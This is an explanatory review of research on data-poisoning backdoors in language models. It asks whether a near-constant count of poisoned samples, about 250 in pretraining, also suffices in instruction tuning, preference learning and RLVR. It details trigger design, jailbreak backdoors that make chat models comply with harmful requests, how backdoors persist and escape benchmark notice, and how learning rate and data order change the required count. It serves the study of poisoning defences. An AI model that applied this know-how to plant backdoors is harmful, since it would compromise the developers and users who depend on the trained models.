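# Whether fixed-count data poisoning attacks extend to instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained models

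## What is a fixed-count poisoning attack, and what would it mean for it to extend?

Data poisoning is an attack in which somebody places harmful examples in a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker directly changes the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). A data poisoner can influence the model only through ordinary training.

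An attacker can use poisoning to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger is in its input. The trigger may be a string of characters or a less obvious feature of the text, and the target behaviour is whatever the attacker wants the trigger to cause. For example, a model might continue English text in English but switch to German whenever a certain odd phrase appears. The phrase is the trigger, the switch is the target behaviour, and the poison is a batch of training texts that switch to German after the phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used this harmless backdoor in part of their experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Checking which language a text is in is easy, and a more capable model has no advantage on the test.

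The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the target behaviour. If 100 prompts contain the trigger phrase and the model switches to German on 80 of them, the ASR is 80%. The ASR is not enough by itself, because a model that always wrote in German would score 100% but users would easily notice the problem. Souly and colleagues therefore also report how often the model stays in English when the prompt has no trigger, and when it contains a phrase that only resembles the trigger.

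The ASR also depends on the number of tries per prompt. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests backdoors planted in models that run commands on a computer. It draws 32 responses to each prompt and counts the prompt as a success if any of them shows the target behaviour. Under that rule, a model with a 2% chance of showing the behaviour in each response would score about 48%, if the tries were independent (1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48). The rule is reasonable for an attacker who gets many attempts, but the resulting ASR is not comparable with one from a single try.

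In a fixed-count poisoning attack, the attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples regardless of the dataset's size. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean text the models trained on.

### What one training example looks like at each stage

A chatbot or agent is trained in several stages, and a poisoned sample takes a different form in each. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues published the data for every stage (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

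Pretraining is the first and by far the largest training stage, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Olmo 3. Each training example is a stretch of a document, such as a web page or an academic paper, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Because examples are plain text rather than requests paired with answers, a poisoned example is just another document, which anyone who publishes online could supply. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the 250-document study, mentions personal websites and blog posts as possible sources. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) adds expired web domains and snapshots of Wikipedia as practical routes.

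Olmo 3 then has a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens, which uses the same kind of prediction on data chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately include instruction data and worked reasoning there, so pretraining is not sharply separated from the training that follows.

Post-training is everything after this that turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. It usually starts with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where each example pairs a request with a good response. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but typically only those in the response. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which took a small model from the earlier OLMo 2 family through all the later stages, set up its instruction tuning this way. A poisoned example for the German backdoor would have the odd phrase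 in the request and German in the response.

Papers differ on who could insert such an example, and the answer may depend on the developer. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though they add that the feasibility of this is less well studied than that of poisoning through the web. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points to crowdsourcing and to contributions from open-source communities, which are hard to vet. Hu and colleagues instead assume that post-training data is usually privately curated and safe, and they give their attacker access only to the pretraining corpus.

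In preference learning, each example consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a judgement of which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first trains a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then trains the main model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the main model on the judged pairs themselves. An attacker can poison this stage by changing only the judgements, marking the German response as better whenever the prompt contains the odd phrase. The most obvious potential attackers are the people who give the judgements. Vassilev and colleagues observe that instruction tuning and RLHF may both draw on large numbers of human participants by design, which adds variety but makes the participants harder to vet.

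Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the odd one out, because the training data contains no response for the model to copy. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, describe an item as a problem with a reference answer, which a rule-based program (the verifier) uses to check the model's own attempts. The model produces a group of attempts at the same problem, the verifier gives each a reward r, and training makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

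A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The OLMo 2 run in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* used groups of 16 attempts. If 4 of the 16 are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6.

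This arithmetic creates an obstacle for the poisoner that no other stage has. An attacker who adds poisoned problems or tampers with the rewards can arrange for the target behaviour to be rewarded, but the model must first produce that behaviour by itself. If none of the 16 attempts is in German, a reward for German has no effect, because every attempt scores the same on that count and training has no difference to amplify. Guo and colleagues consider an attacker who slips prompts into the training set but leaves the verifier alone, and they describe developers downloading compromised public datasets. Developers do reuse public data. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the post-training data of the open model SmolLM3 combines several datasets and includes questions derived from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems.

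### Poison count and poison rate

A dataset's poison count is the number of poisoned samples it contains, and its poison rate is their share of all the training data. Earlier experiments on pretraining mostly fixed the rate, often at 0.1%, which still amounts to many poisoned samples in a large corpus.

A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (such a model is called Chinchilla-optimal), which gives 260 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. Poisoning 0.1% of that corpus would take 260 million tokens. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so an attacker would have to insert about 155,000 of them. But 250 such documents contain only 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the corpus, which is about 600 times less than 0.1%.

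In general, with D tokens of training data, L tokens per poisoned document and a required rate r, the attacker needs

N = r × D / L

documents. If success depends on the rate, N doubles whenever the developer doubles the data, and large models are protected by their own appetite for text. If success depends on the count, N stays put and the rate falls towards zero as D grows. Before anybody ran the experiment there was a decent argument each way. More clean text ought to dilute the poison. On the other hand, larger models learn from fewer examples, so they might pick up a rare pattern that a small model would miss.

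The only way to tell whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the data is to keep the number fixed and vary the amount of clean data. If a backdoor works with 250 poisoned samples among 25,000, that result alone can't show whether the count of 250 or the rate of 1% mattered. According to Souly and colleagues, the earlier studies of poisoned post-training data did not vary the mixture in this way, and often gave only the ratio.

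The distinction matters more in post-training because the datasets are much smaller. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* reports that SmolLM3 had 8 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage and 37.5 billion unique tokens in post-training. The same 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about 0.000005% of the pretraining data and 0.001% of the post-training data, a share more than 200 times as large. So a post-training attack that succeeds with a small number of poisoned examples is less surprising than it looks, and it is weak evidence for a fixed-count rule unless someone has also added much more clean data and seen no change in the attack's success.

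There is also no reason why the constant should be 250 at every training stage. It could be fixed within each stage and still differ a great deal between stages, because the unit being counted differs. In pretraining the unit is a document of well over a thousand tokens, while in preference learning it is a pair of responses and a label for which is preferred. In RLVR the unit is a problem, and 250 poisoned problems with 16 attempts each would lead to 4,000 scored responses, none of which the attacker wrote.

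### Three claims inside the word "extend"

To say that the fixed-count finding extends to the models people actually use can mean any of three things.

For the attack to extend can mean that its success also depends on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, when the poison is in the post-training data. This is the count question. The attacker can influence the instruction examples, the preference judgements or the RLVR problems. The experiment is the one just described, in which the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the amount of clean data grows.

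Extension can also mean that a backdoor from pretraining survives clean post-training. Persistence is how much of the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) remains after this further training. The attacker here is an outsider who can only publish web pages. Souly and colleagues state that they did not assess how likely backdoors are to persist through realistic safety post-training, and they call the earlier evidence inconclusive.

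It can also mean that the results hold for much larger models. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues. Larger models now often also get more training data per parameter, far past 20 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for example, was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, about 170 per parameter. Even if the number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stays constant as models grow, it might not when they also train on eight times as much clean text per parameter.

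A yes to any one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Even if the count determines whether an attack succeeds in instruction tuning, that poison arrives late, with little clean training after it, so its success isn't evidence that a poisoned web page would still have an effect trillions of tokens after the model was trained on it. Hu and colleagues tested whether a pretraining backdoor survives, but they trained all three of their model sizes on the same 100 billion tokens. A given poison rate was therefore the same amount of poison every time, and a finding that the backdoor survives wouldn't show whether count or rate matters. If 250 documents turned out to be enough for a model a hundred times larger, as measured straight after pretraining, clean instruction tuning might still remove the backdoor. Planting a backdoor might also take a fixed count while making it last takes a count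 that grows with the length of post-training.

The claims are easy to conflate when they are cited together. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) cites the near-constant count, then the "sleeper agents" experiments of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which backdoors outlasted safety training, and concludes that further training on clean data is not enough to remove a backdoor. These results come from different experiments, and as Souly and colleagues point out, Hubinger and colleagues did not plant their backdoors during pretraining. Together, the results don't show that a few hundred poisoned web pages can produce a lasting backdoor, though a quick reading might suggest it.

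The target behaviour complicates all three questions. Switching to German and producing gibberish are among the simplest backdoor behaviours. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass a model's safety guardrails, and that nobody yet knew whether the number of poisoned samples needed would also stay fixed for these.

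## What did the pretraining experiments show?

The 250-document result comes from 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch. They trained models of four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters) on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for each size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the data. They trained each of the resulting 24 configurations three times with different random seeds, because training is noisy.

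The attack aimed to make the model output gibberish, meaning a run of random tokens. It came from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, in which Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported the amount of poison as a share of the training data and found that 0.001% was enough to produce this behaviour.

To measure gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gives the T tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_T, each conditional on the tokens before it, then

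perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ)

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Fluent text has lower perplexity than random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant the text was noticeably degraded.

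The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, although the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. On Anthropic's charts of the Chinchilla-optimal runs, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 520 in the other three. With 500 documents, all four models ended with increases of about 355 to 460, so doubling the number of documents did not make the larger models' output more random.

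The extra runs on half and double the usual amount of data are the clearest evidence against the idea that an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. The shares below are calculated from the average length of a poisoned document.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 100 | 0.0028% | no |
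| 600 million | 24 billion | 250 | 0.0018% | yes |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 100 | 0.00084% | no |
| 2 billion | 80 billion | 250 | 0.00053% | yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 0.00016% | yes |

At both smaller sizes, the run with the higher share failed and the run with the lower share succeeded, so the share alone cannot explain the results.

The half and double runs also help separate the effect of clean text from that of model size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but if clean text dilutes the poison and larger models learn faster from few examples, the two effects could cancel and make the number of poisoned documents needed look constant. The half and double runs vary the clean text by a factor of four while keeping model size fixed. According to Anthropic's charts, the 600-million-parameter model started to produce gibberish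 after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents whichever amount of text it trained on, and the 2-billion-parameter model after about 100 to 200. These results rule out the number needed rising in strict proportion to clean text, but a fourfold range is too narrow to rule out a slight dilution, especially when the onset is so imprecise.

The larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, began to respond after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which is about where the failed 100-document runs ended. The finding that 100 documents fail and 250 work therefore describes the three doses that Souly and colleagues tried and does not establish where the threshold lies.

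### The language-switching runs

A full pretraining run is expensive, so Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models with published intermediate checkpoints, for their other questions. The checkpoints include the state of the training procedure as well as the model, so anyone can resume the original run from one of them. The researchers planted the backdoor that switches from English to German in the 6.9-billion-parameter version. This is a more demanding test than gibberish because the model has to stay coherent and change only the language.

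Each training step updated the model's parameters using one batch of 1,024 samples. The researchers started halfway through Pythia's original training and varied the share of poisoned samples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often poisoned batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

The paper's descriptions of these runs don't fully agree. The settings given for them imply overall poison rates between 2% and 50%, and the methods section gives 100 training steps, but the results section describes 300 steps at rates from 0.1% to 5%. The two passages may refer to different sets of runs. Based on the results section's figures, a run at 0.1% contains about 300 poisoned samples and a run at 5% about 15,000.

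When Souly and colleagues plotted the attack success rate (ASR) against the number of poisoned samples processed so far, runs with different poisoning rates fell on nearly the same curve, even though runs with lower rates had processed far more clean text by the time they reached a given count. The fraction of poisoned samples in each batch had some effect, discussed below.

They also tested whether a model already trained on a lot of clean text is harder to poison. They took checkpoints after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 batches and trained each on ten fully poisoned batches, at the same learning rate (the setting that scales each change to the parameters). All three reached a high ASR after four batches. With Pythia's original learning rates, which differ between the checkpoints, the number of batches needed was about the same, although the earliest checkpoint behaved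 more erratically.

An equation that they fitted to the Pythia results contains no term for dataset size at all:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

Souly and colleagues define β as the number of poisoned samples, but the values only make sense for the checkpoint runs if β counts fully poisoned batches. On that reading, the equation gives an attack success rate of about 14% after one batch, 48% after two and 90% after four. They warn that many other functions would fit nearly as well, so the lack of a dataset-size term in the equation describes these runs but doesn't prove that dataset size is irrelevant.

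Four batches are 4,096 samples, far more than 250. The behaviour, the model and the timing all differ from the main experiment, so there is no reason to expect the same constant. Still, the gap shows that the "near-constant number" differs between experiments, even within pretraining.

The researchers then stopped adding poison and continued training on clean text. In one run, they poisoned five batches at the last checkpoint and then completed Pythia's original schedule, which left 995 clean steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the backdoor still worked some of the time at the end. On eight standard benchmarks, the resulting model scored within about one percentage point of the clean model.

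Longer tests, with at least 1,700 clean steps, compared three poison mixtures that had all brought the ASR close to 100%. The backdoors faded at different speeds. One faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a high ASR at the end of poisoning is a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last. Because they tested only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about what causes the difference.

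Right after poisoning, the model switched to German after the trigger and also after some phrases that resembled it. Clean training helped the attacker in one way, by quickly removing this error while the backdoor itself faded slowly.

### Why a count could matter more than a share

Part of the answer is in how training works. After each batch, in the simplest version of the procedure, the parameters change by

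change = −(η / B) × (sum of the gradients of the B samples)

where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size, and a sample's gradient is the direction in which the model's error on that sample would grow fastest. Over the whole of training, N poisoned samples contribute N terms to the total, each with weight η/B. The size of the dataset appears nowhere. Adding clean text adds more steps, and it spreads the poisoned samples further apart in time, but each of them still pushes the parameters just as hard when its turn comes.

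This calculation shows only that a fixed count is possible. It leaves out how clean samples change the parameters between poisoned ones, and it treats every poisoned sample as having the same effect. It also predicts that a larger batch at the same learning rate should weaken the effect of each poisoned sample. Souly and colleagues kept Pythia's batch size at 1,024 throughout, so their runs cannot confirm this. In their fine-tuning experiments, a higher learning rate reduced the number of poisoned samples needed, which is consistent with the calculation.

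#### Samples or steps?

Souly and colleagues found that when more of a batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned samples in total to learn the backdoor. They suggest that the model must take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, however many poisoned samples each step contains. One plausible reason is that samples that train the same behavior produce similar gradients, so a second sample may help more in a later step, after the model has been updated and its remaining error has changed.

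Varying the density of poisoned batches can test whether the number of poisoned samples or the number of poisoned steps matters more. Varying only how often those batches appear can't separate the two, because at a fixed density both counts rise together. Raising the density from 10% to 50% puts five times as many poisoned samples into each poisoned step. The model would then need a fifth as many poisoned steps if only samples mattered, or the same number of steps and five times the samples if only steps mattered. In the experiment, it needed more samples and slightly fewer steps, which is much closer to the second prediction.

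The density result is evidence that poisoned samples do not all have the same effect. The idea that an attack's success depends on the number of training steps containing poison, rather than the number of poisoned samples, is still a conjecture. The amount of poison in each step must also matter to some extent, since four steps were enough when the batches were fully poisoned, while the gibberish backdoor took more than 100 scattered documents. The distinction between steps and samples may not matter for a realistic attack, because a few hundred documents scattered through a huge corpus would rarely land in the same batch, so the two counts would be nearly equal.

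#### Do larger models make up for the dilution?

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that is in some ways cleaner, though it tested memorisation instead of backdoors. The researchers inserted the same passages, biographies and test questions, repeated up to 256 times, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each. At the same number of repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised the inserted text less strongly when trained on the larger corpus, on nearly all tasks. At the same corpus size, the 8-billion model memorised more than the 1-billion one and needed fewer repetitions before memorisation became measurable.

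For memorised text, there is good evidence for both parts of the cancellation explanation: more clean data weakens the effect, and a larger model strengthens it. If backdoors worked the same way, the constant result across Souly and colleagues' four model sizes would be partly a coincidence of training each model on 20 tokens per parameter, and a developer who chose a different ratio would see the result vary with model size.

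For backdoors the evidence is thinner. The backdoor appeared earlier in larger models, which fits the idea that they learn from fewer poisoned examples, but there too the amount of data changed with model size. At a fixed size, the onset didn't visibly move when the clean data quadrupled, whereas Wei and colleagues saw a difference with five times the data. Souly and colleagues say larger models may be more susceptible, provided that clean data has at least a small dampening effect. Nobody has yet measured that effect precisely enough to say whether there is any dampening for a larger model to offset.

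#### Clean text that never contradicts the trigger

 

Another explanation is that an odd phrase invented by an attacker appears nowhere in ordinary web text. The model therefore never sees the phrase followed by normal English in a clean document, so it doesn't learn from clean text that the link between the phrase and the poisoned output is wrong.

For a behaviour without a rare trigger, the share of poisoned data seemed to determine the effect, rather than the number of poisoned samples. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data that made their answers generally favourable to some person or institution. Mixing 2,000 poisoned samples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. A reader commenting on their post suggested that clean data counteracts a broad shift in behaviour, because every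 ordinary answer is a counterexample, but can't counteract a trigger that it doesn't contain. The comparison of the two mixtures is only suggestive, since both might already have reached the maximum effect.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) also dealt with a general preference, but planted it during pretraining. In its 65-million-parameter base model, poisoning 0.001% of tokens moved the preference by 3.0 percentage points, 0.01% by 9.5 and 0.1% by 18.6. The effect grew gradually, unlike the sudden onset in the gibberish runs. Because these figures come from varying the amount of poison, they can't show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data.

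Clean data may even help a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers that a copy of the model had written when instructed to answer in German. The prompt for each list contained the same user name. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the instruction, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts with the name and to none of the others. More training on the poisoned lists alone did not do this. *SilentCall* (2026), another fine-tuning experiment, likewise found that benign data kept its backdoor from activating without the trigger.

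Clarke and colleagues explain their result with a simple regression model, and a stripped-down version of it shows how a fixed count could arise. Let a be the weight that the model puts on the task and b the weight on the trigger. The N poisoned examples have both task and trigger, and call for an output of 1. The M clean examples have only the task, and call for 0. Training minimises

N(1 − a − b)² + M·a² + λ(a² + b²)

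where λ is a penalty on large weights. Without clean data, the task and the trigger always occur together and share the credit equally, so b = N / (2N + λ). As M grows, a goes to zero and b rises towards N / (N + λ), which depends on the poison count and not on M. With N = 250 and λ = 100, for instance, b is 0.42 without clean data, 0.71 with 10,000 clean examples and still 0.71 with a million.

This result depends on the penalty staying fixed as the data grows. If λ were instead 1% of the number of examples, b would fall to about 0.02 with a million clean examples, and the outcome would depend on the poisoned share of the data rather than the count. It is still unclear which version is closer to language model pretraining, but the fading of the Pythia backdoor is relevant. The clean text there also contained no counterexamples to the trigger, yet training on it still weakened the backdoor,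 presumably because updates to shared parameters incidentally disrupted the link.

Forgetting of this kind limits the count rule. If each poisoned document strengthens the link by a fixed amount and each clean batch removes a small fraction of it, the contributions add up as long as training is short compared with the time the link takes to fade. The link's strength then depends on the number of poisoned documents. In a much longer run, old contributions fade as fast as new ones arrive, so the link's strength depends on the share of training documents that are poisoned. In the 13-billion-parameter model, about a billion tokens separated one poisoned document from the next on average, or roughly 500 of Pythia's batches, and the contributions evidently still added up. At the other extreme, Wei and colleagues inserted text only in the first quarter of training, and the model memorised it but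 had forgotten it by the end.

#### What theory has to offer

There is some mathematics behind the idea that contradiction is what matters, though for much simpler models. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned sample can be enough. In their theorem for linear classifiers, the poisoned sample needs a strength r (its length as a vector) of more than

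½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

Here n is the number of training samples, R is the greatest length of any clean input, τ is an upper bound on how much any clean input overlaps with the poison's direction, and C sets how much weight training gives to errors. With no overlap, τ is zero and the requirement is 1/√C, regardless of n. With any fixed nonzero overlap, the requirement grows roughly in proportion to n. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that poisoning leaves a linear model's behaviour on clean data unchanged if that data doesn't vary in the poison's direction.

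This matches the intuition about rare triggers, but the formula concerns strength, which can't be adjusted directly in a web document. The nearest equivalent might be length. Anthropic remarks that an attacker with one guaranteed page could make the page longer. The poisoned documents in the main experiment had the same average length throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of documents or the number of poisoned tokens matters.

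Other theoretical papers reach different conclusions. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) states its bounds in terms of the poison rate and concludes that a small rate produces a poor backdoor, although it finds that attacks work best in directions where clean data is scarce. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) traces vulnerability to a learning problem's "memorization capacity", roughly its room for learning extra rules that ordinary data never tests, and shows that some problems leave no room for a backdoor.

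Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) present the theory closest to language-model pretraining in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They model how much a given share of poisoned data worsens a model's perplexity on clean text, and find an approximate power law in that share. They don't measure backdoors. General damage can depend on the share of poisoned data even if a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, so their law is compatible with the fixed-count finding but doesn't explain it. No theorem yet derives a fixed count for a transformer trained on text.

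### Why a base model cannot reveal a jailbreak backdoor

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and German because they could measure both during pretraining. They would have preferred a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, but a base model (one that has only been pretrained) doesn't refuse. Given the opening of a harmful text, it continues with more harmful text, because that is the most likely continuation. It does this with or without the trigger, so an ASR of 100% wouldn't show that the backdoor worked. The trigger makes a measurable difference only after post-training has taught the model to refuse.

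A test would therefore have to take every model through all of pretraining, then instruction and safety tuning, before researchers could measure anything. There would be no curves showing a backdoor emerge after a certain number of documents. Anthropic gives a similar reason for leaving out backdoors that insert vulnerable code, which researchers can measure reliably only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

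The restriction may affect how many poisoned documents an attack needs. Gibberish and German are both very unlikely continuations without the trigger, so a poisoned document produces a large error that only the trigger can help reduce. Harmful text is already a likely continuation of a harmful prompt, so the error is smaller and the trigger improves the prediction only a little. Training therefore does less to link the trigger to the harmful text. A jailbreak backdoor might then need many more than 250 poisoned documents, or the number might depend on the clean data in some other way. This is also conjecture, and the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues cannot test it.

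## Does the number still decide when the poison is in instruction-tuning data?

Fine-tuning experiments can test jailbreak backdoors, which the pretraining experiments could not. A chat model already refuses harmful requests, so researchers can measure whether a trigger makes it comply. Souly and colleagues ran this attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, and on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through the company's programming interface (API).

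In 2023, Wan and colleagues had already used as few as 100 poisoned instruction-tuning examples to make the T5 language model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. But no experiment had kept the number of poisoned examples fixed while changing the amount of clean data.

### Complying with harmful requests

Each fine-tuning dataset contained three kinds of examples. Harmless questions with ordinary answers made up most of the larger datasets. The poisoned examples were harmful questions that contained the trigger and had compliant answers. The rest were harmful questions without the trigger, answered with refusals to teach the model to keep refusing unless the trigger was present. The researchers trained on the data once, in batches of 32, at a constant learning rate. They ran every setting five times and reported the median. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged whether each answer complied.

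In Llama, the attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned samples and hardly at all on whether the model saw 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned samples. Souly and colleagues can't say why it needed more, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its API fine-tunes models. The explanation might be the learning rate, the size of the model, or the use of LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

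The backdoor was also hard to notice. One of the Llama models was trained on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, refused all of them when it was absent, and refused 93% when the prompt contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger. Its score on ARC Easy, a test of school science questions, fell from 95% to 75%, but a model fine-tuned on 1,000 samples with no poison fell further, to 50%, so a developer who compared the two would not have suspected the poisoned one. The scores fell partly because neither model had practised answering multiple-choice questions with a letter.

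One limitation of these runs is that the researchers always used as many refusals as poisoned samples. A dataset with 50 poisoned samples had 50 refusals whether it contained 900 ordinary examples or 99,900. So half of the harmful requests were always poisoned, and only the clean data unrelated to the backdoor grew.

The result therefore shows that ordinary questions and answers don't dilute a jailbreak backdoor, but it doesn't show what happens when a developer adds thousands of extra refusals, as a large safety-tuning effort might. The extra refusals could make the model refuse even when the trigger is present. They could also help the attacker by making the trigger the only clear difference between the harmful requests the model is trained to answer and those it is trained to refuse.

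### Switching to German

The language-switching runs on GPT-3.5-turbo don't have this problem. All the data consisted of general-knowledge questions with short answers. The clean examples were entirely in English, while the poisoned ones had the trigger after the question and an answer that the model itself had translated into German. Every clean example the researchers added was therefore direct evidence against answering questions in German.

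The datasets had 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At each size, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. If success depended on the share of poisoned data, an attacker who needed 50 samples among 1,000 would need 5,000 among 100,000.

That is strong evidence against a fixed share, but weaker evidence for a constant number. The range from 50 to 90 is wide enough to hide a moderate increase, and because of the cost, the researchers ran most settings only once at the largest size. No clean example contained the trigger, so the clean data never contradicted it. These runs are consistent with the idea that a rare trigger protects the poison from dilution, but they don't test it.

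*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, by Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), reports the same kind of result for a model that screens for harmful content. A small, constant number of poisoned examples was enough, regardless of training set size.

### What the fitted equations add

Souly and colleagues used a program to search for equations that describe their results. For the Llama runs it found

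ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of examples in the dataset and β the number of poisoned ones. The exponent is easier to follow from the inside out. With each additional poisoned sample, 0.86^β shrinks by 14%. As it approaches zero, n raised to that power approaches 1, and the ASR approaches 86%.

To find how much poison an ASR of 80% takes, set the left side to 0.8 and solve for β:

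β = ln( −ln(0.8 / 0.86) / ln n ) / ln 0.86

For n = 1,000, the inner fraction is 0.0723 / 6.91, or about 0.0105, which gives β ≈ 30. For n = 100,000, it is 0.0723 / 11.5, or about 0.0063, which gives β ≈ 34. The attacker therefore needs only about four more samples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. Dataset size enters the equation only as the logarithm of a logarithm, so a billion examples would require about 38 samples, though the equation can't be trusted that far.

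Nobody should rely on this equation. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions behave similarly over the range they studied, that small changes to the data can produce a different equation, and that the result depends heavily on which mathematical operations the search allows. The equation also doesn't fit all of their runs, because it never exceeds 86% and the Llama model described above reached 96%.

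The equation for the German runs has a different problem:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving it the same way gives about 32 poisoned samples for 1,000 examples and 37 for 100,000, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the gap, because the result is very sensitive to the base of 0.9. A base of 0.94, which rounds to 0.9, would give 54 and 63. Either way, the printed equation is no use for predicting how many samples an attack takes. Both equations are better treated as compact descriptions of how little dataset size mattered between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, which the raw results already show.

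### Learning rate and order

The learning rate, an ordinary training setting, changed the required number of poisoned samples much more than a hundredfold change in clean data did. Using datasets of 1,000 examples, the researchers varied GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate through the API's multiplier. The model needed 90 poisoned samples to pass 80% ASR at a multiplier of 1, but only 20 at a multiplier of 16. Llama also needed fewer at higher learning rates.

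The simple account of training given earlier, in which each poisoned sample pushes the parameters in proportion to the learning rate, predicts the direction of this effect but not its size. By that account, a learning rate sixteen times higher should have cut the number of samples needed from 90 to about 6, so the samples' effects evidently don't just add up. In practice, "near-constant" means constant for a given training procedure, and changing the procedure changes the number of poisoned samples needed.

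The order of the data mattered too. For Llama, Souly and colleagues compared shuffled data with datasets in which all the harmful-request examples, both poisoned samples and refusals, came at the beginning or at the end. The attack worked best on shuffled data. When the harmful-request examples came first, it mostly failed, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. When they came last, the attack worked well with 100 or more poisoned samples.

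With only 20 samples, however, the poison had some effect at the beginning and none at the end. The two orders differ only in whether the ordinary examples come before or after the poison, so training on the ordinary examples first must have made the model harder to poison. Consistent with this, poison at the end needed fewer samples in a dataset of 1,000 than in one of 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but they guess that ordinary fine-tuning shifts the model's parameters to a place from which the poisoned behaviour is harder to learn.

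The work that proposed the fixed-count finding also contains an exception to it. When the clean data came first in fine-tuning, more of it raised the number of poisoned samples the attack needed. By contrast, Pythia checkpoints with four times as much clean pretraining needed about as many poisoned batches as the others. It is unclear why fine-tuning should differ.

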